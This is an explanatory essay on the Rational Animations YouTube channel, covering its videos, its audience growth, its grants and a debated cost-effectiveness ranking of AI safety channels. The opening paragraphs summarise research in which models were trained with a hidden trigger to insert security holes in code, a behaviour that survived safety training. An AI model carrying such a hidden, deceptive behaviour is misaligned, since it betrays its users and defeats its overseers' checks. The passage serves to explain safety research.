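Burden's script for *AI Sleeper Agents* shows how these videos begin. An imaginary AI runs nuclear power plants safely for years, and the world comes to rely on it. Then, seemingly without warning, every copy malfunctions and the reactors melt down. The story gives viewers a reason to care about the experiment that follows.

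That experiment came from the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training, but the hidden behaviour remained. However, a fairly simple method of reading the model's internal activity could detect when it was about to misbehave.

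The reactor story goes further than the evidence in one respect. Anthropic planted the hidden behaviour, so the experiment shows that such behaviour can survive safety training, but not how likely it is to arise by accident. The video's summary does say that Anthropic trained the models this way to study deception. The good news about detection needs the same caution, since planted behaviour may be easier to detect than behaviour that developed unplanned.

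Explaining research also risked technical mistakes. Forum readers objected to one script's treatment of "the UAT", presumably the universal approximation theorem, which says roughly that a large enough neural network can imitate almost any continuous function. Much later, Writer agreed that the objections seemed broadly correct, though the script's main author still did not. Writer called it an honest mistake and said that scripts and storyboards "go through multiple rounds of feedback". The checking that michaelchen had recommended in 2021 had therefore become routine, though it did not catch everything.

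In January 2025 the channel released a video on goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained a game-playing AI to collect a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right end of the level. Writer announced the video as "Our new video about goal misgeneralization, plus an apology", a title that gives no reason for the apology. The announcement received no comments on LessWrong and one on the EA Forum.

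### The video with ControlAI

On 2 May 2025, Rational Animations published *What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter*, made in partnership with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on developing very powerful AI. The video follows a timeline from today's chatbots to AGI, which then helps build better AI until the result is smarter than all of humanity combined. It argues that such systems would pose a significant risk of human extinction, and ends by directing viewers to ControlAI.

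The announcement scored 100 points on LessWrong, while the channel's other posts there between January and July 2025 scored 10 to 33. It also drew criticism, including a complaint that a passage about the top AI labs was out of date. Writer agreed, saying the team had written the passage before the Chinese company DeepSeek counted as a top lab and had then failed to notice that it was outdated. Such errors are hard to avoid in videos about current events because animation is slow.

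The more important objection came from habryka, who runs LessWrong and thought that sending viewers to one organisation risked their trust. Writer partly agreed, saying that a general section on what to do would have been more likely to "stand the test of time" because it would not have depended on one group's reputation or on how good one action seemed at the time. But he asked whether habryka had doubts about ControlAI in particular or would have written the same about any organisation, and whether he worried that viewers would stop trusting the channel if ControlAI later did something bad.

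habryka answered the first question by saying that he had reservations about ControlAI and also favoured a general policy against such links, with rare exceptions for robustly trustworthy organisations. LessWrong similarly keeps advertisements and job postings for particular organisations off its front page. It had made an exception for its own fundraiser, which habryka regretted.

Viewers who followed the link would see ControlAI's other material, and habryka expected some of it to stir them up about deepfakes, realistic fake images and recordings of people. In habryka's view, ControlAI did not really think deepfakes were worth banning. It wanted the ban because it would slow AI down, and did not say so. Viewers who later realised this, habryka thought, would feel used, and cooperation on the larger risk would become harder.

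habryka offered no evidence in that reply for this account of ControlAI's motives, and a person can sincerely want to ban deepfakes and also welcome a slowdown. The general argument doesn't depend on it, though. A channel that recommends an organisation lends it some of the trust that its own videos have earned, and has no control over what the organisation does next. Writer's rule of 2021 had protected the forums from his viewers. habryka was asking him to protect the viewers from the places he sent them, which the old rule had never covered.

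## Audience growth and what it cost

The video made with ControlAI had 1.4 million views by mid-September 2025, according to Michaël Trazzi's *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025). Trazzi also makes AI safety videos for YouTube and TikTok. The ControlAI video came out eleven days after the April 2025 count in the table below, at the start of a period in which the channel gained about 119,000 subscribers.

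| Date | Subscribers | Total views | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June or July 2023 | over 150,000 | not given | A commenter on Writer's hiring post |
| 21 April 2025 | 351,000 | 22.9 million | vidIQ |
| Late 2025 or first half of 2026 | 450,000 | 32 million | Ascani |
| 17 August 2026 | 470,000 | 34.2 million | OutlierKit |

Google's *Check your YouTube subscriber count* explains that YouTube shows the public only shortened subscriber counts, so none of these figures is exact. The commenter gave the first one while recommending the channel as an employer, probably before Writer closed applications on 15 July 2023. The date of Ascani's post is an estimate. If the channel grew steadily between April 2025 and August 2026, it would have passed 450,000 subscribers and 32 million views in May 2026, but a successful video early in the period would have made that happen sooner.

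Rational Animations presumably had about 100,000 subscribers in November 2022, when a reader who answered Writer's request for video ideas mentioned knowing nothing about growing a channel to that size. A year later, the script of *Predicting the future with the power of the Internet* (2023) explained prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Its example was a market on whether the channel would reach 200,000 subscribers by the end of 2023, with the chance at 90%. If Writer took this from a real market, the channel was probably close to 200,000 when the script was written.

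The channel gained about 9,000 subscribers a month from mid-2023 to April 2025, and about 7,500 a month from then until August 2026. Growth was uneven. In the 30 days before 21 April 2025, vidIQ recorded only about 4,000 new subscribers and a little under 10,000 views a day. Writer posted no new video on LessWrong between 8 February and 2 May that year, so older videos were probably bringing in nearly all of those viewers. The channel gained 11.3 million views from that April to August 2026, compared with the 4.7 million it would have gained at that daily rate.

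The ControlAI video accounts for at least 1.4 million of the extra 6.6 million views. The videos about Clever Hans and common knowledge, which probably came out later in the period, together had another 1.1 million when OutlierKit counted. The remaining four million or so must have come from the other new videos or from further views of older ones.

Less information is available about the early years. Writer reported that the first grabby aliens video was "going strong" and that YouTube had begun recommending it. A forum reader later told him that his audience loved Robin Hanson's ideas. By mid-2023, some of the channel's videos had passed a million views, according to the same commenter who gave the subscriber count.

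### Advertising, voices and cartoon animals

Writer's early YouTube ads had disappointed him, possibly because people who arrive through ads watch little of a video. When he later heard that the average viewer watched 58.7% of another video, he asked its maker whether the figure excluded people who came through paid ads, since theirs must be much lower, "something like 5%?" If he guessed right, about a dozen viewers from ads together watch as much as one who found the video without an ad.

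By 2022 Robert Miles was narrating the videos. Someone still criticised the audio, and Writer replied that the latest video had seemed better than usual to him and asked what exactly was wrong. The forum user who had disliked the older voices wanted the channel to settle on one voice, arguing that educational channels often take off when viewers feel attached to a presenter, even one who stays off screen, as on the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. That sounds plausible, but a list of successful channels leaves out those that had a steady presenter and failed. The subscriber counts can't be used to test the argument either, because they all date from after Miles took over.

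The same user looked at the channel's eight videos from the past year and noticed that the three least-viewed had dogs or cats in their thumbnails, while the other five did not. If the animals made no difference, the chance of those three videos ranking last would be 1 in 56. But the user found this pattern by looking through the results, and could have remarked on any other that turned up. The videos also differed in subject and age, and older videos have had longer to collect views.

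A better test, which the user also recommended, is to make several thumbnails for one video and have YouTube show them to different viewers. In April 2025 the channel's YouTube description still included the words "We are fans of dogs", and mentioned dogs before stories and animation.

### What the channel spent

Animation took far more of the budget than writing. In *Rational Animations' Script Writing Contest* (2022), Writer offered $5,000 for a script just after hiring nine animators. WilliamKiely questioned that balance because he thought the script mattered more. As evidence, he said the channel's video promoting philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* was significantly better than the one from Kurzgesagt, a much larger animation channel. Writer agreed that he was spending "a lot less" on scripts and expected this to continue as the team grew, because animation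 is much more expensive. By April 2025 the team had about 40 people, according to the channel description on vidIQ.

The channel confirmed to Abramovitch and Austin that its grants totaled $4,395,132 by September 2025. They used this total as its cost, so any unspent money would make the videos look more expensive than they were. Their first estimate had been lower, so the channel's correction reduced its own score in their ranking by about a fifth. Abramovitch said other creators generally wanted him to do the analysis in ways that gave them better numbers. Writer did not comment in the forum discussion of the ranking.

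The confirmed total still doesn't match the known grants. They add up to about $4.7 million as announced, or $3.2 million after the 2024 award was halved, and the public records do not show the reason for the mismatch. Abramovitch and Austin had started from $2.785 million in Open Philanthropy grants, which fits the halved award.

The confirmed total comes to about $96,000 for each of the 46 videos that vidIQ counted in April 2025, or more without the old Minecraft videos. Advertising pays back very little of this. vidIQ estimated the channel's earnings at $454 to $1,400 a month.

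Nick Laing, a forum reader who loves the videos and shows them to groups of friends, was "gobsmacked" by the total. He said he would probably rather fund AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours, if it could keep making videos even a tenth as good as its first for about $100,000. Chana Messinger, who works on that channel, agreed with others that one big success was a poor basis for predicting the next.

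### The cost-effectiveness ranking

Abramovitch and Austin published their comparison of AI safety channels in September 2025. Austin is Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, including AI safety videos, and Abramovitch helps decide where some of its money goes. They wanted to do for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health, which is to estimate publicly how much good each organisation does per dollar. Their measure was the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

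**Quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar = (views × length in minutes × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message) ÷ dollars**

The first three factors give the total time people spent watching, and the other three are judgements:

- **Audience quality** is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world, and higher for viewers with more influence, more resources or an important career choice ahead of them.
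- **Fidelity** covers how important the message is and how well the video gets it across. The average Robert Miles video scores 1, so a video scores 0.5 if two minutes of it are worth one minute of his.
- **Alignment of message** runs from 1, for exactly what the person doing the rating wants viewers to hear, to −1 for the opposite.

Rational Animations had about five views per dollar, according to a recalculation by Michael Dickens, a commenter. Its average video was 11.4 minutes long, and Abramovitch assumed that people watched 33% of each, so each dollar bought about 19 viewer minutes. Multiplying by his audience rating of 4 gives about 75. His fidelity rating, which was less than 0.5 for every channel except Miles's, lowers the result to below 38, and the last factor cannot raise it. This reconstruction is rough because the average length counts popular and obscure videos equally.

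Abramovitch estimated that good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Rational Animations ranked eighth on this measure, although it had the most views of any channel in the comparison. Abramovitch explained that it spent "a boatload of money", more than all the others combined.

Before the quality adjustments, the channel's 19 minutes of viewing per dollar were still about twice what paying for viewing time directly would buy. Abramovitch calculated that paying people the average world income to watch videos would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting existing videos on YouTube would buy about 8. Neither of those two figures includes the cost of making the videos.

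The old Conway video probably inflated the channel's score, though nobody raised this in the discussion. Abramovitch's program collected the views of every video on a channel, so unless he removed that one by hand, it accounted for roughly a quarter of Rational Animations' total. No grant paid for the video, and it has nothing to do with AI.

### Disputes over the numbers

Trazzi, whose own YouTube and TikTok work had received very low ratings for quality, thought Rational Animations should have ranked higher than eighth. He considered its production among the best on the list and objected to Abramovitch rating its audience at 4 and Miles's at 12. He argued that people name Miles first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and is one of the few who show their faces. Laing also thought Miles's 12 was too high and that Rational Animations might deserve a higher rating.

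Abramovitch defended the gap by saying that he had asked about 50 people for their favourite AI safety creators or the ones they watched, and every one had named Miles first. Three had told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. This is some evidence that Miles has influenced people already in the field, but little evidence about who watches Rational Animations. Miles narrates its videos, so some of those people may have had them in mind. The dispute matters less than it seems, because the channel also came eighth on viewer minutes per dollar without any ratings.

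Where Abramovitch had no data from the channel itself, he assumed that people watch 33% of a video, a figure that came from conversations with creators. Dickens suspected this was too low for short videos. Trazzi reported that viewers watched about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his, which is close to Rational Animations' average length, but only 12% of his most popular podcasts. Using 40% would raise the estimate for Rational Animations from 19 viewer minutes per dollar to about 23.

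Miles's figures differed from these estimates. YouTube recorded 46.4 million minutes of viewing on his channel, while Abramovitch had estimated 31.6 million. Miles also thought he had received about $300,000 in grants, not the $1 million used in the ranking, although Austin explained that the larger sum was meant to include the value of unpaid work. After adding his videos for Computerphile, a computing channel, Miles calculated that the ranking had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12. Errors that large make the exact order of the channels unreliable. Rational Animations had less room to move up because it had confirmed its own funding, and its viewer minutes would only have tripled even if every viewer had watched to the end.

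Several commenters doubted that minutes watched were the right measure. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch an hour-long one. Dickens argued that the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first. Abramovitch asked in reply when anyone had last acted on a video of a minute or less. He accepted that later minutes are worth somewhat less than early ones, but not by enough to change his approach.

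Dickens then ranked ten channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, followed by AI in Context with 36. Miles had 7. Rational Animations was ninth with 5, and it stayed ninth when Dickens combined views and minutes in two ways. Its low rank therefore did not depend on counting minutes, though all these rankings used the same cost figures.

They also all stopped at September 2025, but people keep watching videos long after the money is spent, as a commenter called Lucia pointed out. At its spring 2025 rate, Rational Animations would gain about 3.5 million views a year without releasing anything, or about a sixth of the total used for Dickens's figure. That would slowly improve its score, but other channels' old videos keep gaining views too.

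A user called lilly compared viewer minutes to bednets handed out, which matter only if they prevent malaria. In response, Trazzi proposed counting what viewers do after watching. His best example was a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, about emailing politicians over the risks of AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. The ControlAI video had about 18 times as many views, so even 2,000 emails would have been only one for every 700 views, and Trazzi had heard from people at ControlAI and Rational Animations that it produced far fewer.

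Trazzi gave no number for the ControlAI video, so the size of the difference is uncertain. He thought Siliconversations did better because its whole video was about sending the email, while the ControlAI video was mostly about AI risk in general. But he warned that counting emails alone would be short-sighted, since a video can be the first step in a career change that takes years.
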